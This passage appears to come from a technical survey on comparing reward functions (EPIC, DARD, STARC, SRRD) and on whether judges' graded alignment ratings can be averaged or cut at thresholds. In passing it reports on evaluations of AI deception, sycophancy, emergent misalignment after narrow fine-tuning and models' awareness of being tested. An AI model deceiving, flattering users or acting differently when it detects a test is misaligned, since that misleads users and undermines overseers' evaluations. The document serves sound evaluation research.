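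These changes are harmless, as just shown, and they are the only harmless ones. J(π) is a sum of rewards over transitions, each weighted by the discounted number of times π is expected to make that transition, so J is linear in those weights. If two reward functions rank all policies identically, then J₂ = cJ₁ + b with c positive, because two linear functions that order all the available weightings identically are positive affine transformations of each other. The leftover reward R₂ − cR₁ therefore gives every policy the same value. No action can be better than another under this reward, because a policy that took the better action more often would score higher. If V(s) is the value of starting in s under the leftover reward, then every action's expected immediate reward in s must equal V(s) − γ·E[V(S′)], where S′ is the random next state. This is potential shaping with Φ = −V, up to redistribution.

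### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to be invariant to shaping and positive scaling. It is not invariant to redistribution, because redistribution is harmless only for particular transition probabilities, and these may change when developers deploy the agent.

The first step puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of it:

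C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. If we shape R with a potential Φ, the first term gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average over moves out of s′ contributes −γΦ(s′), and the average over moves out of s contributes +Φ(s). Together these cancel the gain. The last average removes the remaining constants.

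The evaluator then samples transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

If the reward depends only on the next state, the canonical form is just the reward minus its mean. Correlation ignores the mean anyway, so it alone determines the distance. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a known reward with one from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The simplest case is a single choice among three outcomes, sampled equally often:

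| Rewards compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3) and (10, 12, 16) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 9) | 0.973 | 0.12 |

In the first pair, each reward in the second list is twice its counterpart plus 10. In the second pair, both lists rank the outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between rewards differ.

EPIC distinguishes a reward function from a non-affine transformation of it, even one that preserves the order of outcomes, because policies can randomise and J ranks them by expected reward. Such policies are lotteries over outcomes, and, as with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, only positive affine transformations preserve every comparison between lotteries. If the agent could only choose outcomes with certainty, any order-preserving transformation would preserve every comparison.

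### How the choice of transitions affects EPIC

If the evaluator never samples the best outcome, (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 9) both become (0, 1), and the distance between them falls to 0. A small distance is therefore evidence of similarity only for transitions that the coverage distribution includes.

Gleave and colleagues make this precise. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for R₂ instead of the best policy for R₁. Its regret, the value it loses as measured by R₁, is at most

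16K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the root-mean-square size of R₁ over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that neither policy ever makes a transition with more than K times its probability under that distribution. Rarely sampled transitions that a trained agent makes often therefore weaken the guarantee.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tests EPIC in a maze where an agent has to steer round a wall. It measures each reward's distance from the true one on transitions sampled from a random agent, an expert and a mixture of the two. It also trains agents on each reward and records their return under the true reward, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained on the true reward itself got returns of −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 in the altered one.

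| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
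| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance distinguishes good rewards from bad ones under all three distributions, even for the new maze. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random agents and experts rarely go there, so the distance is tiny under their distributions, but an agent trained on this reward does badly. The mixture visits the spot often enough for the distance to reveal the difference.

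### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it includes moves such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward function has a definite value for such a move, but a learned one has never seen anything like it and its output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replace the random pairs with predictions from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) transforms the reward to

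R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a predicted successor of s, and S″ of s′. Shaping still cancels, and the evaluator again computes the correlation. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are at least close together.

In a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, one learned reward trained agents at least as well as the true reward did. EPIC gave it a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, nearly what it would give an unrelated reward, while DARD gave it 0.03. In a robot-arm task, one learned reward led to a return of 82 and another to 33. EPIC rated the worse one closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 do little to indicate such a large difference in return. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD becomes sensitive to noise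 when all nearby transitions have almost equal rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is the distance to a target.

### STARC and guarantees about regret

Skalse and colleagues build their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics for a given environment, so the metrics can also remove redistribution. Each metric works in three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Pick any fixed policy π, let V(s) be its value from state s, and replace the reward by c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the next state the environment produces. This is the advantage of taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout. Other canonical forms also qualify if they are linear and remove shaping and redistribution but nothing else.
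2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, for example its Euclidean length or the gap between the best and worst policy's values. A reward that is zero everywhere after step 1 stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example the Euclidean one.

In the one-step example, if π chooses at random, (0, 1, 3) becomes (−0.62, −0.15, 0.77) and (0, 1, 9) becomes (−0.48, −0.33, 0.81). Half the Euclidean distance between these two vectors is 0.12, the same as under EPIC.

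Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by whether it tracks regret. Call d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance then guarantees that switching policies on the advice of R₂ can lose only a small share of the range of values that R₁ allows. Call d complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then means that a large loss is possible. (Completeness also requires distance 0 between two rewards that each treat all policies as equal.)

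In the one-step example, suppose the agent chooses by (0, 1, 9) when the true reward is (0, 1, 3). It may give up the middle outcome for a one-in-nine chance of the best one, which reduces its true expected reward from 1 to 0.33. No other switch it might make using (0, 1, 9) loses more, so the worst-case loss is 0.67 out of a range of 3, or 22%.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. Soundness holds because two standardised rewards that are close on every transition give every policy similar values, so the two rewards can rank policies differently only when those policies are nearly tied. Together, soundness and completeness imply that the distance is 0 exactly when the rewards order all policies identically. Any two sound and complete distances also agree up to constant factors.

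Because of those factors, distance and worst-case loss can rank two learned rewards differently. If the true reward is (0, 1, 3), the distance computed above is 0.17 for (0, 0, 20) and 0.18 for (0, 13, 20). But choosing by the first can lose 33% of the range, while choosing by the second can lose at most 32%. A small difference in distance therefore doesn't show which of two learned rewards is better.

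EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Its regret bound depends on the size of R₁ instead of the range of values policies can achieve, and R₁ can be huge when that range is small. If two reward functions agree on large rewards for impossible transitions but disagree on small rewards for possible ones, their correlation can be close to 1 even though they rank the available policies in opposite orders. Some reward functions that order all policies identically also have a positive EPIC distance between them. DARD has no known regret bound. If every action follows the same loop of three states, all policies are equal, but two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance.

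Part of this follows from EPIC's aim of comparing rewards across environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. In one of their grid worlds, two rewards lead to the same best policy if the agent moves reliably, but not if it sometimes slips towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know how reliably the agent will move in deployment.

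Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean | 0.856 |
| STARC, summed absolute differences | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form with maximum-based norms | 0.052 |

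Canonicalising by the value function beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and measurement. The last row shows that a poor choice of normalisation or measurement can ruin a distance even when the canonicalisation is sensible.

Sampling adds its own errors. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, decoy target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but an evaluator could not have told from 0.90 that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

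### Estimating distances from few transitions

A dataset usually contains only a small fraction of the possible transitions. In a 10 × 10 grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can produce fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC can fail to remove shaping when transitions are missing. They shaped a constant reward over eight states with random potentials 1,000 times and computed the canonical reward of one transition each time. With every transition available, the canonical reward was always the same. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing, it was 7.36. The shaping no longer cancels because EPIC's sample formula divides by the number of transitions a complete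 dataset would have instead of the number actually present.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages mainly over successors that occur in the data. This change alone would leave some of the potential in the canonical reward, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping, relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These are upper limits, so SRRD may not have the smallest error in every dataset. The proof also assumes that almost none of the ordinary successor transitions are missing.

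Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward function, by finding its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Most of the gains were a few percentage points, such as 76% against 69% for EPIC on a grid world with hand-made rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC's value functions because estimating them can take about as much computation as training a policy, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computation.

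### When the true reward is unknown

These distances suit datasets that contain the true reward, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but the true reward is usually unavailable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a reward with a person's rankings of behaviours. Without ties, its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient equals (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward and the person rank in the same order and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Positive scaling doesn't affect it, and neither does shaping if the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states.

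The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can be illustrated with a car that earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Driving that ends in a crash 10% of the time has an expected reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a crash earns −100 instead, the risky driving has an expected reward of −1 and ranks below. For someone who agrees with the first ranking, the second reward has a coefficient of 0.67, since it gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong. But if that person ranks only the three certain outcomes, both rewards score a perfect 1. A later version of the coefficient, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), uses pairs of single trajectories, so it can miss such differences in attitude to risk. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the original coefficient led to a 41% increase in how often they picked rewards that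 trained good policies, but the small sample makes this a rough estimate.

For language models, canonicalisation is the easy step, but omitting it is a serious mistake. If we treat a prompt as the starting state and a whole response as one action, it amounts to subtracting each prompt's mean reward. Pairwise training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, and *Poolwise* (2026) shows that these constants can push the share of reward variance that lies between prompts to almost any level without changing any comparison within a prompt. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 0 and 1 on each of two prompts, and another scores them 0 and 1 on the first prompt but 10 and 11 on the second. The two models rank all policies identically, yet pooling the four scores gives a correlation of 0.10 and a distance of 0.67. After centring within prompts, the distance is 0.

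Scale is harder to handle. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) warns that a reward model's scores for different prompts need not share a common scale. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, as GRPO does, doesn't solve this. It changes how much each prompt counts and, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, the balance between reward and penalty. These distances ignore a single scale factor applied to all prompts, but even that factor matters in penalised training.

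The greatest difficulty is coverage, because a sample contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses and training pushes the model toward high-scoring ones that the sample may lack, as with the "Mirage" reward. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as it was under the coverage distribution, K in EPIC's regret bound is at least 1,000.

Researchers therefore tend to use simpler measures for language-model rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), for example, reports ranking accuracy and the average reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Positive scaling changes neither number. But a reward model that turns true rewards of 0, 1, 3 into 0, 1, 9 has perfect ranking accuracy, and choosing between policies by its mean reward can still lose 22% of the range of true rewards.

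## Can graded ratings of alignment be averaged or cut at a threshold?

Many alignment evaluations use a judge's grades of what a model did, rather than a reward function or choices between responses. The evaluator averages the grades or counts how many fall past a cut-off. Averaging assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally important, while counting assumes that the cut-off marks the same degree of misbehaviour every time.

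### What current evaluations assume about the scale

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, averages its ratings of a model's behaviour. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test over many turns, using simulated users and tools. A judge then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy). In the first release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5 on average for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) runs 181 scenarios with two auditors and has three judges score every transcript, so each model's average on a dimension is based on 1,086 scores.

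Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly meaningful in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could elicit the behaviour. If a researcher adds scenarios on which every model scores 0, all the averages shrink by the same factor, so their order and ratios stay the same.

Comparisons between models can still depend on the judge's scale. Suppose model C scores 0.2 for deception in every transcript, while model D scores 0 in 90% of them and 1 in the other 10%. Their averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so D looks better. Squaring every score preserves the order and both endpoints, but the averages become 0.04 and 0.10, so C looks better. The original average treats one transcript with a score of 1 as being as bad as five with a score of 0.2, and an evaluator who relies on it needs to justify that equivalence.

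A percentage change is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero as well as equal steps. Anthropic reports that more realistic scenarios reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. If a model's score falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in every transcript, it has improved by 50%, but squaring the scores makes the improvement 75%.

Research on emergent misalignment uses counts of misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2025: training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. In the usual test, a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count.

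Like any count of scores past a cut-off, this rule doesn't require the steps on the rating scale to be equal, as long as the cut-offs are rescaled along with the scores. However, it treats an answer at 29 the same as one at 0, and an answer at 31 the same as one at 100. It also assumes that 30 means the same thing for every judge, prompt and rating format. The evaluator must also choose whether to divide by all answers or only the coherent ones. If 40 of 100 answers are coherent and 10 of those are misaligned, the rate is 10% of all answers or 25% of coherent ones.

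### Rounding can reverse a preference

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that average ratings can misrepresent what annotators prefer. They treat each rating as an estimate of utility, so ranking systems by average rating assumes that annotators maximise expected utility and that the ratings are cardinal. They cite a survey of text generation research in which 31 of 38 papers that used rating scales treated the points as evenly spaced, and only one of those papers justified doing so.

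Even spacing would not remove the problem, because people have to round. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, an annotator's utility for a text lies between 0 and 5, and the annotator rounds it up to a whole number. A text worth 2.1 and a text worth 3.0 both get a 3. If r is the amount added by rounding, the average rating ranks system Y above system X, although X has the higher average utility, whenever

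mean utility of X − mean utility of Y < mean r of Y − mean r of X.

Suppose every text from X is worth 3.0, while half of Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1. X has the higher average utility, 3.0 to 2.6. But X's texts are all rated 3, while half of Y's are rated 3 and half are rated 4, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0.

Rounding up adds less than one point, so a reversal is possible only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small gaps are common because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones. But the example depends on texts whose true scores are exactly on a boundary or just above one. If both systems' outputs are spread smoothly over several points of the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each average, so the difference between the averages barely changes.

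They recommend continuous scales, which avoid rounding but not uneven spacing. For open-ended tasks such as storytelling, they instead propose that each annotator read several outputs from each system and estimate the probability that one system writes better than the other. The annotator decides how to weigh good outputs against bad ones, and the evaluator averages the probabilities over annotators.

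Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method by having 90 crowdworkers read stories that a person and four sizes of GPT-3, from Ada (the smallest) to Davinci, wrote for five prompts. The crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 and also compared the writers directly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected larger models to beat smaller ones, people to beat Ada, and people and Davinci to tie.

| First writer and second writer | Expected result | Estimated probability that the first is better | First writer's average rating minus the second's |
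|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | first better | 69% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | first better | 63% | +0.32, not significant |
| Davinci and Curie | first better | 58% | +0.24, not significant |
| Ada and human | second better | 42% | −0.82 |
| Human and Davinci | tie | 54%, not significant | −0.39 |

The direct comparisons matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two, but this count overstates the evidence against ratings. Wherever one writer was expected to be better, that writer was rated higher, though in two cases the difference was not significant. The only real conflict is in the last row, where the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The expectations come from model size and an earlier study, so nobody knows what these annotators actually preferred. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that all their tests had almost full statistical power at the observed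 differences, which is hard to reconcile with two of those differences not being significant. The experiment suggests that direct comparison is more sensitive, but it doesn't show a rating scale reversing a known preference.

### Why almost any comparison of averages can be reversed

Economists have had a longer argument about the same practice in surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, start from the fact that a survey answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of happiness levels. Even if one group's answers dominate another's, the underlying levels may not follow. In one of their examples, the groups answer as follows:

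| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

If the answers are coded 0, 1 and 2, group 1 has the higher mean, 0.65 to 0.60. Bond and Lang then assume that happiness is normally distributed in each group and that both groups move from one answer to the next at the same levels of happiness, 0 and 1. The distributions that fit these answers have means of −0.18 for group 1 and −0.14 for group 2, so the order reverses. Group 1 has more very happy people than group 2 but as many unhappy ones. A normal distribution can fit this only if it has a larger spread, which also puts the unhappy people further down.

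Their theorem generalises the problem. Suppose the happiness of two groups follows the same kind of distribution, with centres m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂. Unless the spreads are identical, the two cumulative distributions cross at

u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂).

Neither group then dominates the other, so some order-preserving rescaling reverses their means. Estimated spreads are practically never identical.

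Take two normal distributions, the first with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. They cross at 0.6. Now replace every level x by e^(cx) for some positive c. This keeps the order, and if we transform the lines between the answers as well, everybody gives the same answer as before. The mean of e^(cx) for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

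e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The exponent is 0.2c + 0.5c² for the first group and 1.125c² for the second. The second is larger when 0.625c² > 0.2c, or c > 0.32. At c = 0.1 the first group has the higher mean (1.025 against 1.011), and at c = 1 the second does (3.08 against 2.01). If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, this transformation won't reverse the order, but −e^(−cx) will for some c, because its mean falls as spread grows.

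Bond and Lang report that several well-known findings depend on such choices. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. Two AI models also rarely have the same spread of alignment, and a model that is usually good but occasionally terrible can have a much larger spread than a mediocre one.

### How unevenly do people space the points?

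A theorem about all possible rescalings doesn't show how drastic a rescaling must be to reverse a result. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that rescaling can reverse the effect of a factor only if that factor moves some people up the scale and others down, and that a reversal often requires people to use the scale in an implausible way.

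Kaiser and Vendrik's main example is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that a country's average happiness doesn't rise with its income over time. As income per person grew in the United States between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. If the three answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly as income grows. It stays flat if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", and rises if the ratio is larger. No coding makes the rise statistically significant, even one that merges the top two answers. Bond and Lang found a significant reversal, but only by letting happiness vary with income among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative".

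The two sides disagree about whether distances between levels of happiness exist. Kaiser and Vendrik assume that happiness is a feeling with a definite intensity, so a coding can be more or less accurate. Bond and Lang hold that happiness is ordinal. They discuss an experiment by Andrew Oswald in which people's ratings of their own height rose roughly in line with their actual height. They think the comparison with happiness fails because height has agreed units. In their view, measuring happiness is like measuring height when people cannot agree whether to use centimetres or the logarithm of centimetres.

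Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how evenly people space the points. Their index of curvature is

C = standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points / largest standard deviation possible.

C is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. With three categories, C is the difference between the two gaps, each measured as a share of the whole scale. The codes 0, 7, 10 for harmful, acceptable and excellent outputs have C = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Models A and B from the running example tie under the codes 0, 6, 10, which have C = 0.2. The tie in the Easterlin example requires C = 0.36.

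In an online survey in the United States and Britain, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then dragged markers for the eleven points along a line to show how far apart they had meant the points to be. The markers started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal spacing. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% said they had meant the spacing to be equal, and few had a C above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height or weight with the real figures, gave average values of C between 0.12 and 0.24.

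This is enough curvature to matter in the worked case. On an eleven-point scale from −3 to 3, the transformation e^(0.32x) has C = 0.18, almost exactly the measured average. The reversal would need slightly more curvature, because a bounded scale cuts off the tails of the distributions.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-estimated more than 40,000 regression coefficients from over 80 economics papers that used such scales. For each coefficient, they searched for the least curved rescaling that would change the result. For wellbeing, where they call a C of 0.15 to 0.20 plausible, they found:

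| Result | Plausible rescalings | Any order-preserving rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a coefficient can reverse | 25% | 60% |
| Significant coefficient can lose significance | 15% | 24% |
| Insignificant coefficient can gain significance | 30% | 60% |
| Average effect of unemployment divided by effect of log income | −2 to −5 | −1 to −10 |

The first row includes thousands of control variables that the papers never discuss. Among the coefficients that the papers base their conclusions on, plausible rescalings reversed almost none that were significant at the 5% level. However, about 85% of coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under a plausible rescaling, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under every rescaling.

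The last row matters when researchers convert ratings into money. In survey data on 1.2 million Americans, equal spacing implies that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With C up to 0.20, it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

In the July 2025 version, Kaiser and Lepinteur concluded that statistical inference becomes "unreliable" under modest curvature, but in the June 2026 revision they call significance "largely robust". The evidence changed less than the wording, since they describe results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 as highly vulnerable in both versions, and the share of very significant results that survive every rescaling rose only from 94% to 95%. The share of signs that a plausible rescaling can reverse also rose, from about 20% to 25%.

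A coefficient's sign corresponds to the verdict that one model is better than another, and a ratio of coefficients corresponds to a claim such as "this training reduced deception twice as much as sycophancy". If judges space their points about as evenly as people do, a clear difference between two averages is fairly reliable, but a ratio is not. Even perfectly equal spacing would only describe how raters perceive the scale. It wouldn't show that avoiding a harmful output is worth as much as turning an acceptable output into an excellent one. Lotteries measure that kind of relative worth.

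### How rating formats change judges' scores

Model judges might use scales quite differently from people. Three studies from 2026 had judges rate the same texts in different formats. They found that the level of the scores changed and, less often, the order of the texts.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three decision models, which return a score directly without writing an explanation. The original rubrics described four levels of humour and five levels of helpfulness or relevance. The researchers replaced them with rubrics of three or seven levels, converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 and measured the average change:

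| Task and new number of levels | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, three | −2.8 | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| Humour, seven | −7.6 | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| Helpfulness, three | +2.2 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, seven | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Relevance, three | +5.9 | +7.9 | +1.1 |
| Relevance, seven | +2.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

When the researchers repeated a request unchanged, individual scores moved by less than 1.5 points on average, so most of these shifts are too large to be noise. Their direction depends on the task and the judge, so no single correction would remove them. Reversing the order of the rubric's levels also shifted the scores, even after the researchers converted them back to the original order.

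The conversion assumes that levels are equally spaced, so the middle description on a three-level rubric always becomes 50, whatever its wording. A judge that gives a text the second-highest of five levels, which becomes 75, has to choose between 50 and 100 when there are only three levels. Some of the shift may therefore come from the conversion, and some from the new descriptions, rather than from a change in the judge's opinion.

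In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Judges that used −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, compared with human ratings on the 1-to-7 scale, even though the two scales have the same seven levels and differ only in their numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the error.

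Changing the rating scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by 0.19 points on the 1-to-7 scale in a typical comparison and by 0.93 in the worst. The typical shift was 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Sentiment scores, on which human raters agreed more closely, shifted by only 0.06.

The order of the texts was more stable. Agrawal and Mamidi report rank correlations between the original format and the new ones of 0.963 to 0.996 for Jev, and 0.903 to 0.938 for Clef Flash's ratings of relevance. If scores are roughly normal, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.96 still leaves about 9% of pairs of texts in a different order, and one of 0.90 leaves about 14%. The correlations describe individual texts, so they don't rule out two AI models with nearly equal averages swapping places.

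Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models grade on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so they differed only in range. Once the scores were converted to a common range, the models agreed well with their own earlier scores on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. Agreement was substantially lower when they rated the quality of summaries and open-ended conversations. The measure of agreement falls if either the level or the order of the scores changes, so a lower value doesn't show which of the two changed.

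No format was best in every case. Li and colleagues found that judges agreed most with people on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly smaller errors with the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales than with the two seven-point scales. The format also affected which judge agreed most with people there. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten judges in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but as low as ninth in two others.

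A shift in the level of ratings doesn't affect a comparison of two models' averages if the shift is the same for both models and the evaluator uses one format throughout. It can invalidate a comparison between studies that used different formats, and it changes how many answers fall below a fixed cut-off.

### Ordinal rating models

Instead of averaging, an evaluator can fit a model that treats grades as ordered categories and estimates the distances between them. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It assigns each AI model an ability θ, each prompt a difficulty δ and each judge a severity α. It also has a threshold τ for each step up the scale. The odds of receiving grade k instead of grade k − 1 are

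e^(θ − δ − α − τ_k).

The thresholds can have any spacing. Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2, with τ₁ = −1, τ₂ = 2 and δ = α = 0. An AI model with θ = 0 gets the three grades with probabilities 24%, 67% and 9%, and one with θ = 1 gets them with probabilities 9%, 67% and 24%. The middle grade is common for both because the step beyond it is hard.

In this model, the grade distribution for a higher θ always dominates the one for a lower θ, given the same prompts and judges. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the codes, but only because the model assumes that distributions never cross. It can't represent the difference between models A and B, whose distributions cross.

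When the data are complete, the Rasch model ranks AI models in the same order as averaging their grades does. The best-fitting θ for an AI model is the one at which its expected total grade equals its actual total. The expected total is the same increasing function of θ for all AI models that faced the same prompts and judges, so an AI model with a higher total gets a higher θ. In the running example, the grades 0, 1 and 2 give A an average of 1 and B an average of 1.2. The Rasch model therefore ranks B first, however unequal its estimated thresholds are, and so do the codes 0, 5 and 10.

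This model has an advantage when the data are incomplete and some AI models faced harder prompts or stricter judges than others. Katoch and colleagues fitted a combination of it and an extended Bradley–Terry model to data from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations that GPT-4 judged. The resulting ranking and an uncorrected one disagreed about roughly one pair of AI models in ten (a Kendall correlation of 0.80). The researchers attribute the disagreement to biases in the judging, such as a preference for longer answers and for models from the judge's own developer, so it isn't evidence that unequal spacing alone changes rankings.

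An evaluator could allow crossings by giving each AI model its own spread, as Bond and Lang do for groups of people, but the means on the underlying scale would then depend again on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Moving the cut-off

An average of whole-number scores from 0 to 100 adds up the shares of answers that reach each level above 0, so it gives all 100 possible cut-offs equal weight. The rule for emergent misalignment puts all the weight on one. An evaluator can check how much that choice matters by recomputing the verdict at many cut-offs. Suppose two models have these shares of answers below each cut-off for alignment:

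| Cut-off | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 5% |
| 30 | 6% | 8% |
| 40 | 15% | 12% |

F looks worse at cut-offs of 20 and 30, but E looks worse at 40. A rating format that lowers all scores by 10 points would therefore reverse the result at a fixed cut-off of 30, because it would count every answer that used to score below 40. If E had the smaller share of answers below every cut-off, its distribution would dominate F's and it would do better on averages too.

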